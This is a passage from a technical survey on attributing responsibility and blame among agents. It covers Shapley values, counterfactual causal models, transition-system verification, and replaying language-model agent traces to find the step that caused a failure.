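This resolves two cases where simply comparing the outcomes with and without each agent fails. When a large refund needs two approvals, the payment becomes possible when the second agent joins. Each agent joins second half the time, so each gets 1/2 and the shares add up to 1 instead of 2. At the cliff, where two of the three men are enough to push the car over, it goes over when the second man joins. Each man joins second a third of the time, so each gets 1/3 instead of 0.

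Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to two vehicles approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow. Even when braking, vehicle 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6. They crash only if neither stops. In one scenario, neither brakes and they collide.

To calculate a coalition's value, Mu and Najib assume its members do what they actually did, while agents outside it do whatever makes the crash least likely. Here, that means the vehicles in the coalition keep driving and the others brake.

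| Coalition (keeps driving) | Outside the coalition (brakes) | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles | Neither | 1 |
| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both vehicles | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Vehicle 1 raises the probability by 0.48 if it joins first (from 0.12 to 0.6) and by 0.8 if it joins second (from 0.2 to 1). Its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. Vehicle 2 raises the probability by 0.08 if it joins first and by 0.4 if it joins second, so its degree is 0.24.

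The two degrees add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a crash had a 0.12 probability even if both vehicles braked, and Mu and Najib hold nobody responsible for that part. They call the remaining 0.88 the *attributable value*. Similarly, if turning left makes a vehicle certain to be late and turning right leaves a 0.2 chance of lateness, a vehicle that turns left can have a degree of responsibility of at most 0.8 for being late.

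### Why the vehicle with better brakes gets more

Vehicle 1 did exactly what vehicle 2 did, yet its degree is more than twice as high. Mu and Najib explain that it had the better chance of stopping. We can see how this produces 0.64 by listing what the ice might have allowed:

- With probability 0.32, either vehicle could have stopped, and they share the responsibility equally.
- With probability 0.48, only vehicle 1 could have stopped, and it has all the responsibility.
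- With probability 0.08, only vehicle 2 could have stopped, and it has all the responsibility.
- With probability 0.12, neither could have stopped, and neither is responsible.

Vehicle 1's average is 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64, and vehicle 2's is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. The degrees therefore describe the two choices not to brake, averaged over all the ice conditions the vehicles might have met. If an investigator found that vehicle 2 could not have stopped on the ice that day, its degree of responsibility for this particular crash would be 0.

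The rule assigns more responsibility to an agent that can do more, which seems fair, but it also means that an agent can lower its degree by becoming less capable. If vehicle 1's brakes had worn down until it also had a 0.6 chance of sliding, its degree would halve to 0.32, and vehicle 2's would rise from 0.24 to 0.32. This could matter in practice because Mu and Najib also study agents that weigh their own responsibility against their reward when choosing a strategy. One remedy is to start the analysis earlier and count the decision not to repair the brakes as an action.

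The assumption that agents outside the coalition do whatever makes a crash least likely also needs defending, since the other vehicle did not brake. Some assumption about outsiders is unavoidable, and if they instead did whatever made a crash most likely, every coalition would have a value of 1 and no agent would be responsible for anything. Mu and Najib appeal to the principle that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it had an alternative that could have prevented it. For an outcome that the agents want, Mu and Najib suggest assuming that outsiders maximise its probability.

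The same degrees follow from a more natural assumption. A coalition now consists of the vehicles that change their behaviour for the better, while the others do what they really did, and its value is how much it reduces the probability of a crash. Vehicle 1 alone reduces the probability by 0.8, vehicle 2 alone by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The Shapley values are again 0.64 and 0.24. The two calculations always agree, because reversing the order of joining turns one into the other. Both compare what the agents did with the best they could have done together, which may be a demanding standard if they had no means of coordinating.

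### Blame for a team's lost reward

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) value coalitions by improvement in this way. They study cooperating agents whose policies earn less reward than they could, and define an agent's blame as its share of the loss. The loss is averaged over all the runs the policies might produce, so the shares do not explain any single run.

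Let J be the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The team's loss Δ is the J of the best possible joint policy minus the J of the policies the agents really follow. For a group S, Δ<sub>S</sub> is the improvement if the members of S switch to their best policies while everyone else carries on as before. The paper sets out several properties that a fair division might have:

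- **Validity:** the total blame never exceeds Δ.
- **Efficiency:** the total blame equals Δ.
- **Rationality:** no group receives more blame than Δ<sub>S</sub>, the improvement it could have made.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally receive equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent that adds nothing to any group's improvement receives no blame.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each group, and never falls when those amounts rise.
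- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent never receives more blame for switching to a policy that earns the team at least as much, if the other agents' policies stay the same.

The researchers compare five methods. *Marginal contribution* assigns each agent blame for the improvement it could have made alone. The *Shapley value* averages an agent's added improvement over all orders of joining, and the *Banzhaf index* averages it over all coalitions of the other agents, each weighted 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as the rationality condition allows. Their own method, *average participation*, splits Δ<sub>S</sub> for each group S equally among the members that can make a difference to some group, then averages the results over all non-empty groups.

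| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | Yes | No | Weaker form | No |
| Rationality | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
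| Performance monotonicity | Yes | No | No | Weaker form | No |

The Shapley value is the only method that combines efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, but it can penalize an agent for improving. Suppose two agents each write half of a program. The team earns 10 if both use a new file format, 2 if both use the old one, and 0 if the formats don't match. Agent 2 uses the old format, so agent 1 raises the team's earnings from 0 to 2 by switching from the new format to the old one.

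| Method | Blame if the formats differ (loss of 10) | Blame if both use the old format (loss of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Agent 1: 1, agent 2: 9 | Agent 1: 4, agent 2: 4 |
| Marginal contribution | Agent 1: 2, agent 2: 10 | Agent 1: 0, agent 2: 0 |
| Average participation | Agent 1: 2.3, agent 2: 5 | Agent 1: 1.3, agent 2: 1.3 |

Agent 1 helps the team by switching to the old format, but this quadruples its Shapley blame. While agent 1 was using the new format, agent 2 could have recovered the whole loss alone by switching to it, so agent 2 received nearly all the blame. Once both use the old format, neither can improve the outcome alone, so they share the blame for the loss equally.

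Marginal contribution rewards agent 1 for the switch, but it assigns 12 units of blame for a loss of 10 in one case and none for a loss of 8 in the other. Average participation also rewards the switch and never assigns more blame than the loss, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned. The researchers prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Average participation satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies only when the change of policy does not alter which agents can make a difference.

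### Testing the methods, and the rule against over-blaming

Two simulations show the same trade-offs. In the first, one agent steers a piece across a grid where some cells carry penalties, and a second agent can override its moves but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans its interventions using a model of the first, and the researchers varied that model's accuracy. The second agent performs best when its model is accurate, so a method that encourages good performance should assign it the least blame then. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

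In the second simulation, four agents move through a graph, and at each step the team earns a reward only if at least a certain number of them choose the lower level. All four always choose the upper level. The Shapley value distributes the whole loss however many agents the task requires. The other methods depend heavily on that number:

- If one agent is enough, marginal contribution blames each of the four for the entire loss.
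- If the task needs two, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality blame nobody, because no agent could have helped alone. The Banzhaf index assigns one and a half times the loss, since each agent is pivotal for three of the eight coalitions of the others.
- As the number rises from one to four, average participation goes from assigning the whole loss to assigning a fifteenth of it.

These calculations require the agents' policies, which an investigator may have to estimate from recorded runs. The paper therefore proposes *Blackstone consistency*, which requires that an agent never receive more blame when the policies are uncertain than it would if the investigator knew them exactly. The rule is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

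The researchers tried three ways of calculating Shapley blame from uncertain policies. Using a single best estimate typically over-blamed an agent, increasingly so as uncertainty grew. Using the plausible policies with the highest reward kept the total blame within the true loss, but an individual agent could still receive too much. The third method separately assigned each agent the lowest blame it could have under any plausible policies. This satisfied the rule against over-blaming an agent, but the total blame shrank as uncertainty grew.

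Among the methods that satisfied the rule, average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge, while the Shapley value explained more of the loss. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the estimation errors were small. A method can always avoid over-blaming by assigning less blame, but Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that under-blaming is also harmful, since agents that face no penalty for bad behaviour have no reason to improve. They conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

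### Responsible states in a failing run

Software verification uses the same mathematics to find which part of a system is responsible for a particular failure. Engineers describe the system as a *transition system*, a set of states and the possible moves between them. A program called a model checker then looks for a run that reaches a bad state. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) divides responsibility for such a run among the states, treating each state as a player. Backward responsibility concerns a run that has happened, whereas forward responsibility concerns every run that could happen.

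To value a coalition of states:

1. Leave open every possible move from the states in the coalition.
2. For every other state on the failing run, delete all the moves except the one that the system made. The paper calls this *engraving* the run.
3. Make an assumption about states that are neither on the run nor in the coalition. In the *optimistic* variant their moves help to avoid the bad state, and in the *pessimistic* variant they lead towards it where possible.
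4. Give the coalition a value of 1 if the right moves from its states now guarantee that the system avoids the bad state, and 0 otherwise.

The paper's example is a railway with three switches. Switch 1 sends a train to switch 2 or switch 3, and each of these can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. In the failing run, the train goes through switches 1 and 2 and onto the unfinished line.

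Switch 2 could have prevented the accident on its own. Switch 1 could have sent the train to switch 3, but nobody observed where switch 3 would have sent it. The optimistic assumption is that switch 3 would have sent the train to its destination, so switches 1 and 2 each bear 1/2 of the responsibility and switch 3 bears none. The pessimistic assumption is that changing switch 1 would have helped only if switch 3 had also been set correctly. Switch 2 then bears 2/3 of the responsibility, and switches 1 and 3 bear 1/6 each.

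The optimistic variant is quick to compute but not very informative. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, note that every responsible state receives the same value, so the result only lists the responsible states. The pessimistic variant can rank states but requires much more computation. Deciding whether a state has any responsibility is NP-complete, and calculating how much it has is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Checking every coalition is practical only up to about 30 players, which can form about a billion coalitions. For larger systems, the 2024 paper on power indices estimates the values by random sampling.

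Reducing the number of players also helps. Baier and colleagues group states into *actors*, for example by program module or by the value of a variable. This brings the method closer to dividing responsibility among agents, but the grouping affects the result. If one controller operates both switch 1 and switch 3, it could have prevented the accident by itself. Its pessimistic responsibility is then 1/2, although the two switches' responsibilities total only 1/3 when they are separate players.

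The original method covers only safety requirements, which have the form "never reach a bad state". Baier and colleagues (2025) extend it to requirements that the system must eventually reach a good state, or must keep returning to one. A finite run can't show that something will never happen, so the failing run ends in a loop that repeats forever. Requirements to reach a good state are about as hard to analyse as safety requirements. For requirements to keep returning to a good state, the optimistic variant can still list the responsible states quickly, but their responsibility values may differ and are harder to calculate.

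The 2025 paper also introduces a faster way to find the responsible states. The algorithm starts with all the states in one block and keeps splitting the blocks that make a difference until each of these contains a single state. In a model with almost a million states, only one of them responsible, it finished in under two seconds, while checking coalitions directly ran past the 60-second limit. The algorithm doesn't help when every player is responsible, and on a small model of that kind it was slightly slower than checking coalitions directly.

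One case study combined this algorithm with grouping by module. Its model of a medical laboratory had ten centrifuges and 1.7 million states, and the laboratory could report more clean samples than there were. In less than 30 seconds, the tool assigned a responsibility of 1/2 each to Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler that distributes the samples. Centrifuge 5 could stop too early because of a bug in the comparison that checks whether three minutes have passed. The scheduler worked correctly, but it could have prevented the error by never sending a sample to that centrifuge. The values therefore measure power over the outcome and do not distinguish a faulty component from a working one that could have worked around the fault.

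The tool requires a complete, finite model without probabilities. To use it on a language-model agent, an investigator would have to list the moves the agent could make at each point and ignore how likely the agent was to make each one.

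## Inferring what would have happened from a recorded trace

Every measure of responsibility so far compares a run with altered versions of it, which requires working out how those versions would have gone. This is easy with a full set of equations and known noise, but a real trace contains neither. An investigator has to build the equations from a model of the environment and the agents' policies, then infer the noise from what happened. More than one set of equations will fit the same data, and the choice between them can change an agent's responsibility from 0 to 1.

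### From a trace to a causal model

The investigator starts with the trace, the agents' policies, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that it is always possible to rewrite these probabilities as equations with noise terms. For one agent that sees the whole state, the equations are

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ) and Aₜ = g(Sₜ, Vₜ)

where Uₜ is the chance element in the environment and Vₜ is the chance element in the agent's choice.

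The noise terms are independent, so if the trace records every state, the investigator can work one step at a time, inferring the noise and applying it to a different action. The altered run may soon reach states that are not in the trace, so the calculation has to cover every state and action at every step. The result is a *counterfactual decision process*, with separate transition probabilities for each step of the recorded run.

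Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, applied this method to simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They learned a model of the environment from 1,000 traces, trained a treatment policy on it, and computed how each patient would have fared under that policy. In 10% of the traces, the model implied that a patient who died would probably have lived. For one of these patients, all five counterfactual runs ended in discharge, although the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag had deliberately hidden glucose from the model, which had learned that patients whose other vital signs were normal could usually go home. A faulty model of the environment will produce faulty counterfactuals, whatever causal assumptions an investigator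 adds.

### Two models that fit the same data

Even a perfect model of the environment may not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent has to upload a file and has time to try only one of two servers, each of which accepts half of all uploads. The agent tries server A, and the upload fails. The model doesn't determine whether server B would have accepted the file.

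Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, made separately for each upload attempt, and let Y be 1 if the upload succeeds and 0 if it fails. In one model, Y = U on either server, which would be correct if the servers shared a network connection that was down half the time. In another model, Y = U on server A and Y = 1 − U on server B, which would be correct if the servers took turns going offline for maintenance.

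The failure on server A shows that U was 0. If the same coin determines both servers' outcomes, B would also have failed, so the agent's choice made no difference and its responsibility is 0. If the coin is reversed for B, B would have succeeded, so choosing A was a but-for cause of the failure and the agent's responsibility is 1.

Both models imply that each server accepts half of all uploads. The agent cannot find out which model is correct by making more attempts, even if it picks servers at random, because each time it sees only how one server responds, not how the other would have responded at that moment. An engineer who could check both servers at once could tell which model is correct, but only by observing the coin.

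These two models are the extremes of a range. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, describe a causal model as a *coupling*, a joint distribution over what happens under one action and what would happen under another. Here the coupling depends on a single number q, the probability that both servers would fail on the same occasion. q can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the chance that B would have worked after A failed is 1 − 2q. If the servers failed independently, q would be 1/4 and the chance would be 1/2. The data determine how often each server fails, but not q.

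### Gumbel-Max models and counterfactual stability

Most studies of agents choose a *Gumbel-Max* model, as the Goofspiel experiment did. Oberst and Sontag introduced it to avoid a kind of counterfactual that seems unreasonable. Their numerical example has four outcomes, which we can think of as the possible fates of a parcel on two delivery routes:

| Outcome | Route taken | Other route |
|---|---|---|
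| Returned | 25% | 0% |
| Late | 25% | 25% |
| Damaged | 30% | 25% |
| On time | 20% | 50% |

One way to write the equation is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and treat the noise as a point on the line. The parcel arrived late, so if the outcomes follow the order of the table, the noise was between 0.25 and 0.5. On the other route, that range corresponds exactly to "damaged", so the parcel would have been damaged. This is strange, because the other route damages fewer parcels and makes just as many late. If "on time" is placed before "damaged", the same range falls under "on time", and the parcel would have arrived on time. Both orders reproduce every percentage in the table.

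Oberst and Sontag exclude the strange answer by requiring *counterfactual stability*. Let i be the outcome that happened and j any other outcome, with probabilities p under the action taken and p′ under the alternative. If p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ, then j could not have happened under the alternative. The parcel was late, and the ratio p′/p is 1 for "late", 0.83 for "damaged" and 2.5 for "on time". Under the alternative, it could have arrived on time but could not have been damaged.

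A Gumbel-Max model gives each outcome a score, log pᵢ + gᵢ, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Each gᵢ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which we can compute as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u. Outcome i then occurs with probability pᵢ. To compute a counterfactual, the investigator draws many sets of g values that agree with the recorded outcome, replaces p with the probabilities p′ under the alternative action, and counts how often each outcome occurs. A formula from Lorberbom and colleagues gives the late parcel a 77% chance of still being late on the other route and a 23% chance of arriving on time.

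For the two servers, the probabilities are the same under both actions, so the same g values select the same outcome. Server B would also have failed, and the agent's responsibility is 0. Stability alone implies this result because both ratios equal 1. It therefore rules out alternating maintenance, even though no one has checked the maintenance schedule.

When there are only two outcomes, assuming stability always gives the most lenient assessment of a failure. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies *monotonicity*, which means that the action with the higher chance of success never fails where the other would have succeeded. The two actions then fail together as often as the data allow, which minimizes the chance that switching would have helped. If server B accepted 80% of uploads, the chance that it would have accepted this one would be 60% under stability, but could be as high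 as 100% under other models that fit the data.

With more than two outcomes, stability can also permit counterfactual outcomes it seems designed to exclude. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) imagine a treatment that leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, lowers the chance of a middle one from 30% to 20%, and raises the chance of the best one from 50% to 60%. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, stability allows the bad outcome under treatment for an untreated patient who had the middle one, because treatment makes the middle outcome less likely and leaves the chance of the bad one unchanged.

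Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-Max is not the only stable model, which Oberst and Sontag had left as an open question. For example, a stable model could make the parcel certain to be late on the other route, whereas the probability under Gumbel-Max is 77%. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that Gumbel-Max does not, in general, preserve the recorded outcome as often as possible, and that no fixed rule can do so for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. They propose learning a model for a chosen purpose, such as estimating treatment effects with low variance. This is sensible when estimating an average over many runs, but low variance is not evidence about what would have happened in a particular run.

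For language models, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel-Max is the only possible model if each option gets a fixed score plus its own noise and the option with the highest total is chosen.

### Noise monotonicity

An alternative is to assume that a variable's values have a fixed order and that raising the noise never moves the variable down that order, whatever came before. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) call this *noise monotonicity* in *Agent-Specific Effects*. They prove that noise-monotonic equations can represent any multi-agent decision process, whichever order is chosen for the values. The assumption therefore restricts the counterfactuals without restricting the data that the model can fit.

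Once the order is fixed, each counterfactual probability has only one possible value. The probability that the noise would produce x under one action and x′ under another is the overlap between their two stretches of the line:

max(0, min[P(X ≤ x), P′(X ≤ x′)] − max[P(X < x), P′(X < x′)])

If we rank failure below success in the server example, failure occurs when U is between 0 and 0.5, whichever server the agent chooses. The overlap is 0.5, which equals the total probability of failing on A, so server B would have failed too and the agent's responsibility is 0. Ranking success below failure gives the same result. The assumption excludes the reversed coin because raising U would help one server and harm the other.

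Noise monotonicity and Gumbel-Max give the same result for the servers but different results for the parcel. With the outcomes in the table's order, noise monotonicity implies that the parcel would certainly have been damaged on the other route, which violates stability. Outcomes such as the length of a delay may have a natural order, but an order is harder to justify for a choice of tool or direction.

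Triantafyllou and colleagues tested what happens when the order is wrong, using six simulated agents that could move up, down or straight through a graph. Wrong orders could cause large errors in the estimated effects, but exactly reversing the right order caused little error. This is because reversing the whole order leaves every overlap in the formula the same size.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) also assumes noise monotonicity in a simulated sepsis example. At step 10, the clinician followed an AI system's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation, and the patient's treatment failed. The researchers estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Ordering the patient's possible states differently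 could change that figure, even though the model would fit the recorded treatments equally well.

Domain knowledge can sometimes decide between causal models that fit the data equally well. Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, describe two such models in which exposure to a risk factor raises the rate of a disease from 1/3 to 2/3. In the first, half of the unexposed people who fell ill would have stayed healthy if exposed, while in the second, none would. An epidemiologist who is confident that exposure never protects anyone can reject the first model. Vlontzos and colleagues extend this reasoning to more than two outcomes with a condition they call *counterfactual ordering*, which requires the equations to be monotonic. They object that Gumbel-Max has its own built-in restriction, which may not suit a domain that needs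 a different one.

### Bounds over every compatible model

An investigator with no grounds for choosing a model can report the range of answers from all of them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this by treating each noise value as a complete list of what would happen after every action in every state. The two servers need only four lists, one for each combination of success and failure. But a process with 10 states and 4 actions has 10⁴⁰ lists, far too many for a computer to search.

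Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the exact bounds. Let P be the probability that the recorded outcome had under the action taken, and P′ the probability of the outcome of interest under the alternative. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (P + P′ − 1)/P) and min(1, P′/P)

For the servers, both probabilities are 1/2, so the range runs from 0 to 1 and the data don't narrow down the agent's responsibility at all. The range is narrower in the refund example. Looking up the rules would have lowered the agent's chance of granting the refund from 0.6 to 0.1, so the chance that it would have granted this one anyway is between 0 and 17%. The probability that the lookup would have prevented the refund is therefore at least 83%, whichever model is right.

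Investigators can narrow the range by adding assumptions. Lally and colleagues assume both stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that an outcome that occurred never becomes less likely in the counterfactual, and a possible outcome that did not occur never becomes more likely. They added the second condition because Gumbel-Max can violate it. In one of their examples, Gumbel-Max raises the probability of a state from 60% to 65%, although the recorded action could have led to that state and did not.

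| Assumption | Chance that server B would have worked |
|---|---|
| Same coin for both servers | 0 |
| Reversed coin for server B | 1 |
| Independent coins | 1/2 |
| Stability, including Gumbel-Max | 0 |
| Noise monotonicity, in either order | 0 |
| Counterfactual monotonicity alone | 0 to 1/2 |
| None | 0 to 1 |

The width of the bounds depends on how random the environment is. With no assumptions, the average width was 0.10 in a grid world where moves usually went as intended and 0.65 in a noisier version of the same grid. Bounds as wide as 0.65 soon become useless over a run of many steps. Assuming both stability and counterfactual monotonicity reduced the two widths only to 0.08 and 0.55. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024), however, reports that stability and a related monotonicity condition can often make bounds much tighter.

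Across five environments, the formulas also produced a counterfactual decision process 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-Max, which has to draw random samples. Lally and colleagues then searched each process for the policy with the best worst-case result. Under the least favourable compatible model, these policies did better than the Gumbel-Max policies in every environment, as expected, since they were designed for that test.

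Bounds are also possible when the trace omits the state. Haugh and Singal consider a woman who dies of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refuses to cover regular scans. Because nobody knows how the disease progressed while she went without scans, they infer the possible stages from the existing records, then bound the probability that scans would have saved her life.

All these bounds assume that the investigator knows the transition probabilities, but in practice they usually have to estimate them from recorded runs. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each probability with a confidence interval. Their bounds cover every value in the intervals and every causal model that meets the two assumptions. They tested the method by bounding the total reward that a better policy would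 have earned in the grid world, where the true average was 333:

| Source of the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact values | 249 | 387 |

With a million runs, nearly all the remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model, and collecting more runs cannot remove it.

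### Searching for the actions that mattered

Even with a settled causal model, an investigator usually cannot test every set of actions, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the length of the trace.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, search for causes within a fixed computing budget. They use the definition of a cause based on agents' information, together with the Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility. Their method, RA-MCTS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that concentrates on branches that have scored well so far. It repeats these steps:

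1. Choose a step in the trace, an agent, and a different action for that agent.
2. Either add another change or stop.
3. Recompute the run with the same noise. If the outcome changes, the changes form a possible cause with its contingency, and each agent's score is its share of the actions, m/k.
4. Use the scores to decide where to search next.

Causes have to be minimal, so once a set of changes reverses the outcome, the method skips every larger set that contains it. If it later finds that a smaller part of an earlier set also reverses the outcome, it erases the earlier set's scores from the tree.

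Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested RA-MCTS on lost games of Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, again limiting each cause and its contingency to four actions. In ten-card Euchre, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. For ten-card Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. In the largest version of Goofspiel, with 13 cards, RA-MCTS reached the best known values in 96% of runs.

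The figures for exhaustive search include the work of confirming that no better answer exists, which RA-MCTS does not do. It is fairer to compare RA-MCTS with a brute-force search through the same tree and count only the steps each takes to reach the right answer. On that measure, RA-MCTS needed almost five times fewer steps in one version of the games and at least 30% fewer in four others.

Those tests assumed the noise was known. When it was unknown, the researchers drew ten possible sets of noise values for each trace, ran the search on each, and averaged the results. In more than 75% of runs, every agent's estimated degree was within 0.25 of the true one. Some of this error would remain even with an unlimited budget, because the trace does not fully determine the noise. The tests also assumed that Gumbel-Max was the correct causal model, so the error could be larger in a real investigation.

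In their 2026 paper, Lally and colleagues look for the smallest number of changes to the agent's actions that would have achieved a chosen expected reward under every model within their bounds. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run and stores the best result the agent could guarantee for each state, step and number of changes still allowed. A 40-step run with 1,000 states needs about 1.6 million entries, which avoids listing about a trillion sets of steps at which the agent might have acted differently.

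In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing a single action would have avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but none of those runs would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% would have reached it. So the number of actions that mattered depends on which better outcome the investigator is considering. Gumbel-Max often underestimated how many changes were needed, so an investigator who relied on it could conclude that one different action would have been enough when it might not have been.

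Lally and colleagues describe these minimal changes as a robust counterpart to actual causes. A policy replaces the fixed set of alternative actions, so the changes can depend on the states the altered run reaches. The method finds one smallest solution rather than every cause, so it cannot provide the degrees of responsibility that RA-MCTS estimates for each agent.

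## Re-running a language-model agent to find the step responsible

An investigator can look for the step responsible for an outcome by restarting a language-model agent from a recorded point, using the agent itself in place of most of the causal model. But the restarted agent also makes every later choice again, so the result mixes the effect of one step with random variation in all the steps after it.

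### Causal Agent Replay

Shah built a tool for this called Causal Agent Replay. To test a step, it does the following:

1. Restore exactly what the agent had in front of it at that step, including its instructions, its tool descriptions and the whole message history. All earlier actions stay as recorded.
2. Draw a new action from the same policy.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and score the outcome from 0 to 1.
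4. Repeat this many times, and compare the outcomes with the recorded one.

The difference is the step's total effect, which is the change in the outcome when everything after the step is free to respond. The tool reports a confidence interval with each effect because a limited number of re-runs gives only an estimate.

Redrawing the action is one of five interventions. In the refund example, an investigator could also:

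- force a particular action, such as refusing the refund
- replace a tool's result, for example with an order record showing that the purchase is too old
- edit the message history, for example by deleting a planted instruction
- swap in a different model from that step onwards

Editing the history needs care if the agent has already changed something outside it, for example by deleting a file. If the investigator removes the deletion from the history but leaves the file missing, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a test measures only the effect of what the agent is shown, given the world as it now is. To measure the total effect, the investigator must either restart the agent from before the deletion or change the history and the files together.

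### The point-of-commitment rule

Suppose that reading the customer's message makes no difference to the refund, that the agent then grants the refund 60% of the time, and that it always pays once it has decided to. The refund then goes out in 60% of re-runs, whether we restart the agent before the decision or before it reads the message. Both steps therefore have an estimated effect of 40 percentage points, but reading the message has one only because restarting there makes the agent decide again.

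Shah's remedy is the *point-of-commitment* rule, which picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. This is the last step where choosing again could still prevent the failure. Restarting at the payment call or the confirmation always ends in a refund, so the rule picks the decision. In a synthetic three-step model, the rule picked the decisive middle step.

Two mistakes may cause a failure only jointly, as with the two approvals for a large refund. If we redraw each mistake while keeping the other, we count the failure twice. If we redraw the other mistake in every comparison, neither seems to make a difference. Shah therefore also estimates Shapley values for the steps. A coalition is a set of steps held at their recorded actions, and its value is the chance of a bad outcome when the agent redraws all the others.

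Shah's test case is a synthetic model in which two steps must both go wrong. The reported totals correspond to each step going wrong 30% of the time when redrawn:

| Steps held at their recorded mistakes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| One | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Holding either mistake adds 0.21 if it is held first and 0.70 if the other is already held, so each has an exact Shapley value of 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes, and about 0 for a third step that didn't matter. The one-at-a-time method gives 0.91 for the earlier mistake and 0.70 for the later one. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91.

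The tool samples random joining orders until it reaches a spending limit. It re-runs the agent again each time a coalition comes up, because reusing an earlier estimate would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

### Fresh noise or the same noise

Mahale argues that the confusion between early and decisive steps comes from how investigators treat the noise after the redrawn step. Shah's method gives all the later steps fresh noise, and Mahale calls the result the *marginal* total effect. The alternative is to redraw one action and reuse the recorded run's noise for every later step. Mahale calls this result the *common-random-numbers* total effect, after the name simulation researchers use for the technique.

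To compare the two, Mahale planted a known causal structure in a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

- Steps 1 and 3 toss a fair coin and affect nothing.
- Step 2 is a retrieval, which also tosses a fair coin.
- Step 4 is a tool call. It copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and otherwise produces the opposite.
- The outcome is the average of the retrieval's value and the tool call's value.

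In the recorded run, the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. The total effects are:

| Step | Fresh later noise | Same later noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect on anything | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. No effect on anything | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh noise, redrawing step 1 changes nothing by itself, but the agent then redraws the retrieval, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval directly has the same effect. Both effects always equal 0.5 minus the recorded outcome, so no number of re-runs can distinguish step 1, which is inert, from the retrieval, which is decisive. Steps 3 and 4 also have equal effects, because after redrawing either one, the tool call still copies the retrieval nine times in ten.

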